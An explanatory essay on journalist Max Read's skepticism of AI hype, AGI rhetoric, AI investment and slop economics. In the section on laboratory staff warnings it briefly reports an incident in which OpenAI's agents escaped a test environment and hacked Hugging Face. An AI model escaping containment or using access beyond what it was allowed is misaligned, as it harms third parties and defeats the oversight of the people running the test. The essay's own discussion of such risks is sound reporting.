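# Max Read's skepticism of generative AI hype and the AI investment boom

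## Who Max Read is and how he describes the waves of AI hype

Max Read is an American journalist and critic of the technology industry. Since 2023 much of his writing has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. He thinks the industry and its admirers have oversold it. He calls himself an "AI skeptic", though the label is an odd fit because he also thinks the software is useful and getting better.

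Most of the products he discusses run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known chatbots built on LLMs. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term that most often means a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

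Read came to the subject from internet culture, with no background in computing. According to Brooklyn Magazine's *People in Your Neighborhood*, he worked at the news and gossip site Gawker from 2010 to 2015 and became editor-in-chief. He resigned in July 2015 with Tommy Craggs, the parent company's executive editor. CNN (2015) reported that the two were protesting a vote by the company's business managers to take down a contested story about a media executive. Read then edited Select All, a New York Magazine technology site that had just launched when he appeared on the radio station WNYC in April 2016. He returned to WNYC in the winter of 2018–19 to discuss bots, fake clicks and fake businesses online, nearly four years before ChatGPT was released.

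Read's newsletter, Read Max, comes out about twice a week, and he bills it as a guide to the future. It costs $5 a month or $50 a year. By August 2025 he was earning a full-time salary from subscriptions, and at least one issue since then has carried an advertisement. He also writes for New York Magazine and The New York Times.

Read made most of his argument in six pieces over twenty months. The first was a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who in early June 2024 published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page forecast that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that China might build it first. That same week, in *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts*, Read complained that the forecast's main graph plotted nothing anyone could observe or measure. He called progress since GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the previous year, "incremental", and thought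 that talk of a race with China was sustaining enthusiasm that was otherwise fading. Investors took Aschenbrenner more seriously, and by October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund, Fortune (2025) reported.

In *Drowning in Slop*, published in New York Magazine in September 2024, Read (2024) turned to what people were making with the tools. The article appeared online as *The Internet's AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*. Slop is low-quality AI-generated material that people produce in bulk, usually to earn money from online platforms. Read opens with Neil Clarke, founder of the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, who from late 2022 received dozens of versions of the same lifeless story about three scientists saving the Earth. Some still included the request to ChatGPT.

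*The A.I. backlash backlash* followed in March 2025, and Camille Bromley interviewed Read for the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) in April. Read published *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* in August. Its title borrows a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Read agrees with them but also means the phrase as an insult, saying that AI is normal in the way that Facebook is normal. The last of the six, Read's *A.I.'s pandemic moment* from February 2026, gives his fullest account of the waves of hype.

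### The waves since ChatGPT

A hype cycle is a rise and fall of public excitement about a technology. Read sees one long cycle running since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, with smaller waves on top of it. He calls the smaller waves "epicycles", after the small circles that turn on larger ones in ancient astronomers' models.

Read had not yet developed this scheme in early 2023, when he admitted in a post made up of seven questions that he did not know what to make of AI, or even quite what the word covered. He compared it with web3, the cryptocurrency-based internet that investors had been promoting shortly before. AI had impressive things to try but no agreed vision of the future, whereas web3 had a clear vision but little for ordinary people to try.

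Read later dated the first wave to most of 2023. The loudest people on social media predicted upheaval soon, and one promised that AI would eliminate the jobs of the weakest third of computer workers within 24 months. Then the shortest deadlines passed, and much of the AI that people encountered was useless or worse. Read's examples include the AI features that Google added to Search and Apple added to its notifications, which he thinks nobody had asked for. In the backlash that followed, AI came to represent an overly powerful technology industry, and people in creative fields who admitted using it drew heavy criticism.

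By March 2025 Read saw a backlash against AI skepticism. The technology columnist Casey Newton had accused skeptics of studying AI's current limits while its developers kept extending them. The forecaster Nate Silver had scolded the political left for ignoring AI, and Ezra Klein of The New York Times was telling his audience that AGI was close. Read noticed that they named few opponents. Newton mentioned the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus but conceded that Marcus did not exactly hold the view Newton was attacking. Read thought they were really objecting to a dismissive tone on social media.

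In explaining why the mood had shifted, Read gave little weight to whispers from industry insiders, who had said much the same for years. He gave more weight to Deep Research, a type of product that searches the web and writes a long report. Following Narayanan, he suspected that the report format impressed people as the chatbot's fluency once had, and hid mistakes just as well. But he also offered a plainer explanation, that answers had become more reliable since 2022 and that people with no financial or ideological stake in AI had found uses for it in their work.

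The next low came in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was rumored to be a step toward AGI but which Read found an ordinary upgrade. Others noticed the same shift in mood. *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), from Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast hostile to the industry, collected gloomy headlines from that week, including a Los Angeles Times column telling readers to prepare for a crash. In *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, Marcus thought it might be. These critics had long wanted the mood to change, but the headlines they cited came from ordinary newspapers. In September, Read and the writer John Ganz discussed on the *Read Max* podcast whether an "A.I. bubble" was bursting.

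Five months later, Read thought the public was at or near a new peak of AI hype. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored well in tests, and a social network for bots called Moltbook had spooked people, but he attributed the peak mostly to two agents from Anthropic. Claude Code is a command-line tool for programmers, and Claude Cowork is its equivalent for general use. He thought they were the first LLM products to get wide attention whose most obvious purpose wasn't making slop. He had used Claude to build a small tool for his newsletter. The agents also frightened programmers, who saw that their employers might conclude the tools could replace them.

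The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted the essay *Something Big Is Happening* on X amid this mood. He asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most were still going to restaurants and planning trips. He argued that AI was at a similar stage, that it would be much bigger than Covid, and that no job done on a screen was safe in the medium term. The essay had 75 million views by X's count. Read declined to argue with its substance but was puzzled by its success, since he had seen nearly all of it before in posts aimed at managers. He concluded that it succeeded because people on X wanted a frightening essay about AI that week. He also quoted the journalist John Herrman, who saw it as translating AI insiders' excitement and despair for outsiders.

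Read noticed that enthusiasts, who had talked about AGI a year earlier, were now comparing AI to Covid, which everyone had lived through and which had left the world worse but still recognizable. He took this as a sign that opinion was converging. Fewer people expected a singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence runs beyond human control, and fewer dismissed AI as a scam. Each swing in opinion was smaller than the last. He expected the current excitement to fade too, by early 2027 at the latest. He thought deindustrialization or the internet was a better parallel than Covid, because both changed society over decades without a single decisive moment.

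### How far to trust a reading of the mood

Read's account of these waves is one critic's reading of X, Bluesky and the larger newspapers. He jokes that he is "a professional assessor of vibes", which is an accurate description. He quotes posts and columns, and sometimes warns that he is speaking anecdotally. Apart from the view count on Shumer's essay, he gives no measurements that others could check, such as article counts, polling or a sentiment index.

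Read has also changed where he draws the boundaries between cycles. In March 2025 he counted the first excitement and the backlash as two cycles, and said he would not yet call the new mood a hype cycle. By February 2026 he had merged the first two into a single epicycle and treated the new mood as the start of the second. This isn't dishonest, since people usually see the shape of a period afterwards, but a scheme this loose can fit almost any run of good and bad press.

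ChatGPT's audience grew enormously over a period in which Read describes two collapses of enthusiasm. The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* gives ChatGPT 100 million users within two months of its launch, and 900 million a week by February 2026, by OpenAI's count. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting users, and they can't show whether growth stalled along the way. Read's waves describe what people who write and post said about AI, which is narrower than what the public did with it.

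Later events have contradicted one part of Read's claim about convergence, that apocalyptic talk was dying down. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that the singularity had already begun, and Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg published long posts about "superhuman AI". *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered all of these statements. In September, seven months after Read made his claim, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that such fantasies had crowded out discussion of the harms AI was already doing.

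Read's account fits later events better. A new backlash arrived in 2026, which Newton described in his newsletter, Platformer, as anger and anxiety turning into organized opposition. In a Gallup survey that May, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area. The complaint in 2024 was that AI was a fake, but people who fear for their jobs or organize against data centers are mostly not saying that.

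### Doubting the technology and doubting the business

In the CJR interview, Read separated two positions that are often both called skepticism. Technical skeptics doubt that AI can do what its makers promise. Financial skeptics may grant that it is impressive but doubt that anyone will make money from it. A person can hold either view without the other, and enthusiasts can likewise be enthusiastic about only the technology or only its financial prospects. Read also described a third group, including many illustrators and writers, who object to AI because it threatens their living and would not be reassured to learn that it works.

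Marcus is both a technical and a financial skeptic. He has argued since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that the technology was too weak to support the claims made about it, and since August 2023 that the economics make little sense. The usual example of a financial skeptic is Ed Zitron, a writer known for long analyses of AI companies' accounts. Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated Zitron's case in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Zitron is introduced there as one of the first people to call AI a bubble.

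Read's technical doubts have shrunk. He called progress incremental in June 2024. In March 2025 he granted that the models had become much more dependable, though he still saw evidence that improvement was slowing. In February 2026 he wrote that AI had advanced "by basically any metric". He also hoped that wider adoption would help the skeptics' cause, because people who use a tool every day learn where it fails and stop being in awe of it. He still objects to the idea of AGI as a threshold that the technology will one day cross.

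Read's views on the finances of AI are harder to pin down. He told CJR that a journalist could drop the term AGI without claiming that AI would never turn a profit, and he has little patience with skeptics who are waiting for a market crash to prove them right. He also has a personal grievance, because Vox Media, which owns New York Magazine, licenses its articles to OpenAI, and the company's lawyers refused when he asked to keep his article on slop out of the deal. He signed because he needed the fee, and guessed that the piece was worth between five and fifty dollars to OpenAI. Two of his seven questions in 2023 were who was making money from AI and who was being exploited by it. He has kept returning to those questions, and much less often to whether the business as a whole will be profitable.

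## Does talk of AGI serve to raise money?

Read would like journalists to stop using the term AGI. He argues that nobody could check whether AGI had arrived, because it has no widely accepted, measurable definition. In March 2025 he complained that people use the term for a science-fiction apocalypse, a transformed job market and any strong new model. He also thinks it makes a slow, uneven process sound like a single deadline. In his interview with CJR, he compared the popular idea of AGI to Dr. Frankenstein throwing a switch and said it distracts people from what AI is already doing in business and politics.

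Read also complained to CJR that journalists who imply a huge economic change is close are helping AI companies raise capital, whether they mean to or not. He thinks journalists have more influence over AI than they had over earlier internet products, because Facebook depended on ordinary people signing up, while AI's future depends more on bosses, investors and politicians who have heard that it will cut labor costs. Journalists can still reach those people.

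Read goes too far when he adds that AGI could never have a proper definition because intelligence is a cultural idea. OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone could turn that into a list of jobs and test a system on them. The cutoff would be arbitrary, but so are the official dates of recessions, and economists still find those useful. His criticism of how people use the term is stronger. Most people who say AGI is coming don't commit to a test, so they can easily redefine the term when a predicted date passes.

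### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Read's most concrete evidence was a contract between OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft. The programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to cover its costs. Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

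A great deal of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "capability" to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI's board could declare this at its "reasonable discretion".

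Read found this definition of AGI funny and called it one of the few that could be verified. It was less verifiable than he suggested, because OpenAI's own board would judge whether the systems could earn the money. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, was said to be worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

Read also suggested that loose talk of AGI in the press could benefit Sam Altman through this clause. The connection was always weak, because OpenAI's board would have had to defend an estimate of future profits, and a newspaper column about AGI would hardly have helped with that. At most, it might have made a declaration of AGI seem less strange.

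The companies have since rewritten the terms twice. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even if AGI came first. But verification by the panel would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, so a good deal of money depended on it.

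In February 2026 the two companies jointly confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. In April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Microsoft published the same terms on its blog. OpenAI's announcement does not use the term AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. Read's point about the contract was fair in the spring of 2025, but it no longer holds.

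### What a small chance is worth

Investors can pay for the prospect of AGI even if no contract mentions it. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion. That chance adds $500 billion to the company's expected value, before discounting for the wait. An investor who expects to wait ten years and wants a return of 10% a year would discount the $500 billion to about $193 billion. If the investor then reads a run of excited columns and raises the estimated chance to 6%, the undiscounted figure rises by $100 billion, even though the company has not sold anything more.

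Nobody can measure whether the true chance is 1%, 5% or 20%, so confident talkers have a lot of room to influence the estimate. This makes Read's theory of how hype raises money plausible. But the calculation would be the same if 5% were an honest and accurate estimate. It also doesn't depend on a definition of AGI, only on a company becoming extraordinarily valuable. Read doesn't give an example, in either his newsletter or the CJR interview, of an investor who paid more because of something a journalist wrote.

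### Aschenbrenner's forecast and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner comes closest to such a case, though he was promoting his own forecast. He published *Situational Awareness* and announced an investment firm in the same week of June 2024. His backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Patrick and John Collison, who run the payments company Stripe. Read saw the whole launch as a pitch to investors. But these investors already knew the industry from the inside and didn't need to learn about AGI from a newspaper.

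Aschenbrenner based the forecast on "effective compute", which he counted in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, breaks the calculation into its parts. Bigger training runs add half a step each year, and better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, add another half. One-off gains from what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", such as getting a model to reason in stages, add more. By 2027 the total is roughly five steps beyond GPT-4, a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner expected this to produce another jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

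According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development. That would be a reason to expect a fairly sudden change, and Read doesn't answer it with his joke about Frankenstein.

Read mostly criticized the charts. He asked what effective compute meant, and how anyone knew that the label "Smart High Schooler" on one chart described GPT-4. He is right about the labels, which are loose analogies, but too harsh on effective compute. Researchers can estimate it roughly from the size of a training run and how much less computing newer methods need to reach the same score.

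In a footnote, Read borrowed a better objection from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. We assume that a person who passes an exam can handle similar problems, but a language model that passes may fail a slightly different version. High scores can therefore make a model seem to understand more than it does.

Read's claim that progress was already behind Aschenbrenner's schedule now looks wrong. When the essay came out, the leading score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was about 60%. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would master the test within a generation or two. According to Dubach, one of Google's models had reached 94.3% by May 2026. Mitchell's caution applies to that test too, but it can't explain away the practical uses that Read himself has since found for the tools. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts were less accurate. He expected the US government to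 take over the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 and to tighten controls on exports of AI chips. By May 2026 there was no sign of a takeover, and the government had loosened the controls.

Another investor once asked him why his fund, also called Situational Awareness, was a hedge fund rather than a venture capital firm, the more obvious way to back AI. According to Fortune (2025), he answered by pointing to the effect that AGI would have on the entire global economy. Several of his former OpenAI colleagues thought he was repackaging hype as a fund pitch.

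The Decoder reported that the fund had eight employees and peaked at $45 billion. In late July 2026, Aschenbrenner told investors that it had returned 439% in the first half of the year and invited them to put in more money by August 1. Within days, AI stocks were falling and banks were demanding more collateral for the money he had borrowed. Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that the fund lost 67% in July and sold most of its stocks to Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm. Because of its earlier gains, the fund was still up about 80% for the year.

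Despite those gains, anyone who had joined at the start of July lost money, because the fund fell 65% over the third quarter, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). In the November letter that disclosed the loss, Aschenbrenner forecast that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in 2028.

This supports Read's view that Aschenbrenner's forecast doubled as a sales pitch, but it is little evidence of whether the forecast is right, since borrowing can ruin an investor who is wrong only about the timing. There is also little reason to think Aschenbrenner was pretending, since he bet the fund on the forecast. By his own account, he had also given up close to a million dollars in OpenAI shares by refusing, when he left, to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

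### Why Klein and Roose listened to the insiders

Ezra Klein and his New York Times colleague Kevin Roose could accept all of Read's points about money and still think he was missing something more important. In March 2025 Klein told his audience that "person after person", from AI laboratories and government, had been telling him they expected AGI within two or three years. His guest that week was Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI and was not raising money for a laboratory. Roose argued soon afterward that most people were underestimating what was happening.

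Their case is strong because it doesn't require the insiders to be right. People in the laboratories see models months before anyone else, and Casey Newton pointed out that those who study the technology for a living were often more worried than critics who wrote about it from outside. Klein admitted that nobody knew much about what AGI would do to jobs or to war, or which country would build it first. He complained that governments had not prepared, partly because nobody could say what preparing would mean. Laws and schools take years to change, so it would be reckless to wait for certainty if there is even a modest chance that the insiders are right. The investor's calculation follows the same reasoning, but applies it to an enormous profit rather than an enormous disruption.

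Read gave such rumors little weight and replied that even the smartest insiders had little credibility left on when AGI would arrive. He thought journalists should keep some distance from the people they cover and not borrow their vocabulary. He liked the view of the political scientist Henry Farrell and his coauthors that large models are closer to a new printing press than a new mind. He also wanted a prominent believer to explain why cryptocurrency had failed to change the world as promised and why AI would be different.

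Klein partly answered that last challenge by saying that much of what he was describing already existed and worked. The period his sources predicted runs until the spring of 2028, so neither side has yet been proved right about the dates. Read's advice about vocabulary is sensible, but a government that dropped the term AGI tomorrow would still have to decide how to prepare for software that might do a large share of office work.

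A forecast can make money for the person who offers it and still be true. The profit affects only how far people should rely on that person's word. If a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not it believed so, the announcement is almost no evidence, and people have to look at what the models can do. A warning that harms the speaker's own interests deserves more attention, because fewer people would give it without believing it.

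### Warnings from laboratory staff

Several such warnings came in 2026. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had 159 million views within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

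The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, saw this as more of the same. He accused the industry of talking the press into a self-serving doomsday panic while more ordinary dangers of rushed AI got less attention. In his description, journalists were telling people that software had gained human-level awareness. But in the posts that started the argument, Coxon and Hubinger wrote about what future systems might do and how badly prepared the companies were, and did not claim that software had gained such awareness.

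Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that AI companies are "flawed messengers". People can reasonably suspect them of marketing, or of wanting rules that suit them. But he points out that Hubinger gave similar warnings in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed and long before Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. Hubinger therefore can't have invented the warnings to help with the share sale.

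The political response is another problem for the marketing theory. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the hack was one reason Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones. It is hard to see what a company would gain from a ban on its main line of research, even if it might welcome regulation that burdens its smaller rivals.

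It is harder to tell how much Coxon himself gave up. He left a job at one of the world's most sought-after companies while it was preparing to go public, but employees who leave usually keep the shares they have already earned, so he may have lost less than it seems. Many others had left before him, including another safety researcher who quit Anthropic in February to pursue a poetry degree. Companies this large will always have some employees who fear the worst, and the public hears about the ones who resign. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

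## What the products are used for and how far they have improved

In September 2024 Read thought that people mostly used generative AI to make spam. Within a year he was writing about people who had fallen in love with chatbots, and by February 2026 he had an AI agent writing software for him. He has not withdrawn his earlier views. In a footnote to his praise of the agents, he predicts that the "slop era" will never end.

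### The slop economy

In *Drowning in Slop*, Read called slop "akin to spam", and the AI-generated stories submitted to Neil Clarke at Clarkesworld fit that description. The magazine pays 12 cents a word, and a ChatGPT prompt could be as short as "Write a 1,000-word science-fiction story", so a sale would have brought $120 for about a minute's work.

Clarke's *A Concerning Trend* (2023) describes a slow rise in plagiarized stories from the early days of the pandemic, some disguised with rewording software. These were a minor nuisance, but in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, 38% of submissions ended in a ban. On February 20, more than 50 stories arrived before noon, and Clarke stopped accepting new ones. Quartz reported that he banned more than 500 people that month, at a magazine that usually got about 1,100 submissions a month.

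Clarke found most of the fakes easy to reject, so the scheme probably earned the senders very little. He blamed people who waved money around in YouTube and TikTok videos and told viewers they could make it with ChatGPT. He later built a crude spam filter with volunteers' help, and it was still working when he spoke to Read, according to Victor Tangermann of the news site Futurism. He worried more that magazines would shut out new and foreign authors if they took work only from writers they already knew or blocked whole regions.

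Facebook paid more dependably. A Kenyan who made images for the site told Read about asking ChatGPT for ideas for high-engagement pictures of Jesus, then feeding the ideas into Midjourney, an image generator. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* traced the money to a "performance bonus" that Facebook paid for popular posts. Many recipients lived in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, and had learned how to earn it from YouTube influencers or guides sold on Telegram.

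In one such lesson, a teacher named Gyan Abhishek points to an AI-generated picture of a starving old man covered in bugs. He says it got 700 likes within a few hours and must have earned $100. At the rate he quotes of $100 per thousand likes, it would have earned $70. People who teach these schemes have a reason to exaggerate, but some of the payments were real. Gizmodo highlighted a spammer whose earnings page showed $431 beside a picture of a train made of leaves.

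Abhishek also told viewers that most of the traffic came from abroad, mainly the United States, where advertisers pay more for each view. A creator in India can therefore earn American advertising rates while paying Indian living costs. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, found Chinese creators doing much the same. One said he made money from a "productivity gap" between himself and people who did not use AI. Another described taking hit videos from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and recirculating them on foreign platforms.

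Meta, which owns Facebook, told 404 Media that it encouraged creators to use AI tools for "high-quality content" and acted against fake engagement. This approach can still allow an AI-generated picture of a starving man if real people share it, in which case the creator collects a bonus and Meta sells more advertising.

Read has since put more of the blame on platforms and less on the software. He pointed out in *What is "slop," exactly?* that internet users were calling things slop years before the word meant AI output. He suggested that slop is anything its makers have "fully optimized" for easy production and consumption, until it looks like everything else in its field. This definition covers formulaic screenplays and lookalike SUVs, but he admitted that it might also cover hammers, even though nobody minds that hammers are alike.

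In 2026, Read's *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?* discussed Nick Lichtenberg, a Fortune editor who had written more than 600 stories since the previous July, many with AI help. AI-assisted stories brought in nearly a fifth of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025. Read argued that online publishing had long rewarded speed and volume, so a tool that produces text cheaply solves a real, if debased, problem for publishers. That made it harder for him to see AI as a scam.

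Clarkesworld does not fit Read's theory well. The magazine has no feed or algorithm. It had offered to pay strangers by the word since before ChatGPT, but the offer attracted few cheats until producing a story took almost no effort, and then they came in large numbers. The incentive had to be there first, but the software did more of the damage than Read's theory allows.

Music gives a better idea of how much of this material people want. The French streaming service Deezer runs software that detects fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported almost 75,000 such uploads a day in April. By October there were nearly 90,000 a day, according to Song (2026) in the Korean outlet Wikitree, but AI tracks still made up only 1–3% of listening. Deezer judged 85% of the streams of AI music in 2025 to be fraudulent, which usually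 means that bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI music is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Spotify, Apple Music and several other streaming services divide royalties according to each artist's share of total streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explained, so each fraudulent play takes money from other artists. Deezer withholds payment for the fraudulent streams it catches.

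*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects, more than 42 million by October, out of its recommendations. The company credits its own measures for the low listening figures. So the figures show that few people seek out AI music, but not how many would leave it playing if Deezer recommended it. On Facebook, which was paying people for popular AI images, the images reached an enormous audience. That difference supports Read's view that platforms largely decide how far slop spreads.

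### Chatbots as companions

*A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* discusses how attached people become to chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users were used to, with GPT-5. To Read, much of the grumbling sounded like the short-lived complaints that follow a redesign of Facebook or Instagram. But some users were grieving. GPT-4o had been warm and flattering, and the new model was cooler. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The moderators of a forum for people with AI boyfriends published an emergency post to help members cope, and a member of a similar forum called the new model "a taxidermy" of the old one. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

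Read found all this normal by the standards of Silicon Valley, which has made money from compulsive attachment to software for almost two decades. Following the writer Kelly Hayes, he argued that OpenAI and Meta both foster dependence, and that it matters little whether they then sell advertising or subscriptions. OpenAI had recently said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, an obvious dig at Meta, and had begun reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. Read compared these reminders to TikTok's daily limits and Instagram's "Take a Break" messages, which came after similar criticism.

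Read's harshest example was an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters had published parts of the document, and Meta said it was revising the rules. Read contrasted them with Sam Altman's prediction that graduates in 2035 might leave college for well-paid jobs exploring the solar system. He found it much easier to see how the Facebook of 2015 had led to Meta's rules than how those rules would lead to jobs in space.

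The GPT-4o episode is weaker evidence for Read's argument than Meta's rules are. A company that wanted only dependence probably would not have replaced its most flattering model with a less warm one, though it might well have brought the old one back. Read also passed over an economic difference between chatbots and social media. An extra hour on Facebook costs Meta little and lets it show more advertisements, whereas an extra hour on ChatGPT uses a lot of computing and brings in no more money from a subscriber, who pays a flat monthly fee. In August 2025 OpenAI had good reason to want subscribers who were reluctant to cancel, but less reason to want them to spend more time on ChatGPT.

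Advertising has removed much of that difference, so Read's comparison with Facebook fits ChatGPT better now than when he made it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan, and the tests began in February. The company promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. That promise addresses the fear of biased advice, but longer conversations now give OpenAI more chances to show advertisements.

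Reddit posts don't show how common this kind of attachment is. Read also cited a growing number of reports of delusions brought on by chatbots, some in people with no history of psychosis, and thought chatbots might prove worse for people than social media. He didn't estimate how many people were affected, but a problem affecting one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users would affect about 900,000 people.

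### Claude Code and the ten-minute widget

Read was much more enthusiastic about Anthropic's agents. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, he called Claude Code and Claude Cowork "extremely cool and impressive", especially for people like him who had never been able to program. He had Claude build a tool that gathers material for his weekly roundups and assembles the posts. It took very little effort to make, and he estimated it would save him about ten minutes a week.

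The tool Read made with Claude saves him ten minutes a week, or less than nine hours a year, which is a small change to office work. He would never have hired a programmer to save that little time, so Claude didn't take anyone's job. He also had a list of other small tools that he had wanted for years and could now have. Most of this would not show up in economic statistics, because he paid nobody for the work and sells nothing extra.

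A professional programmer has a harder job. Read's tool has one user, who can put up with its faults and will notice if a post comes out wrong. Software for a bank has to handle strange inputs and attacks, and other people have to maintain it for years. One of Read's subscribers, who does analytics at a technology company, commented that AI wrote code very quickly but had not made software engineering any faster there, because writing code was only part of the work. His or her comment and Read's account are both individual impressions from early 2026. They are compatible, because an agent can greatly help someone who couldn't program at all while helping an experienced programmer only modestly.

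### Was progress slowing?

In December 2024, Casey Newton criticized skeptics for, as Read quotes him, "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while the people building it kept raising the ceiling. The criticism is fair when applied to anyone who caught a chatbot inventing a fact in 2023 and stopped paying attention, because models were changing so quickly that a list of their failures could be out of date within months.

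In March 2025, Read conceded that asking a chatbot a factual question was no longer necessarily worse than Googling it, since the newer models gave sources that people could check. He used AI himself to clean up transcripts and to find words on the tip of his tongue. He still suspected that the most common use of ChatGPT was cheating on homework, and he acknowledged that he and other satisfied users might be fooling themselves about how much time they saved.

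In the same post, though, he wrote that there was growing evidence that AI's capabilities were improving more slowly. GPT-5's lukewarm reception five months later seemed to confirm this. He took it as further support for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose paper *AI as Normal Technology* had appeared in April.

They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they don't think it helps to treat it as a humanlike mind. They also distinguish inventing new methods from building products and getting organizations to change how they work, which takes longer. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, partly because owners had to rearrange them around the new motors. By the same reasoning, AI could improve very fast while the economy changed slowly.

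In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to readers who had taken GPT-5's reception as support for the thesis that AI is a normal technology. That thesis is about how institutions absorb a technology over decades, so a single release, whether disappointing or spectacular, is weak evidence for or against it.

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A formal version of that argument passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Newton was right about the ceiling, and Read was wrong about where the technology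 was heading, despite any signs of a slowdown in March 2025.

We can learn less from these proofs about most paid work. A famous conjecture states exactly what someone has to prove, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A failed attempt only wastes some computing, so a laboratory can let a model fail a thousand times and keep the one answer that works. Parts of programming are similar, because a programmer can often write tests that the code must pass. A lawyer advising a nervous client, or an analyst deciding which of twenty findings belongs at the top of a report, has no such test. The proofs do undermine any argument that some jobs are safe just because they take rare intelligence.

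Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, tested six recent models on something closer to an ordinary job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

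An average of 82% could still be worth a lot of money, because an employee who starts from a good draft may finish much sooner, and a company might then need fewer employees. Two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. But Epoch is a single employer, and the models might do better or worse at a company with different work.

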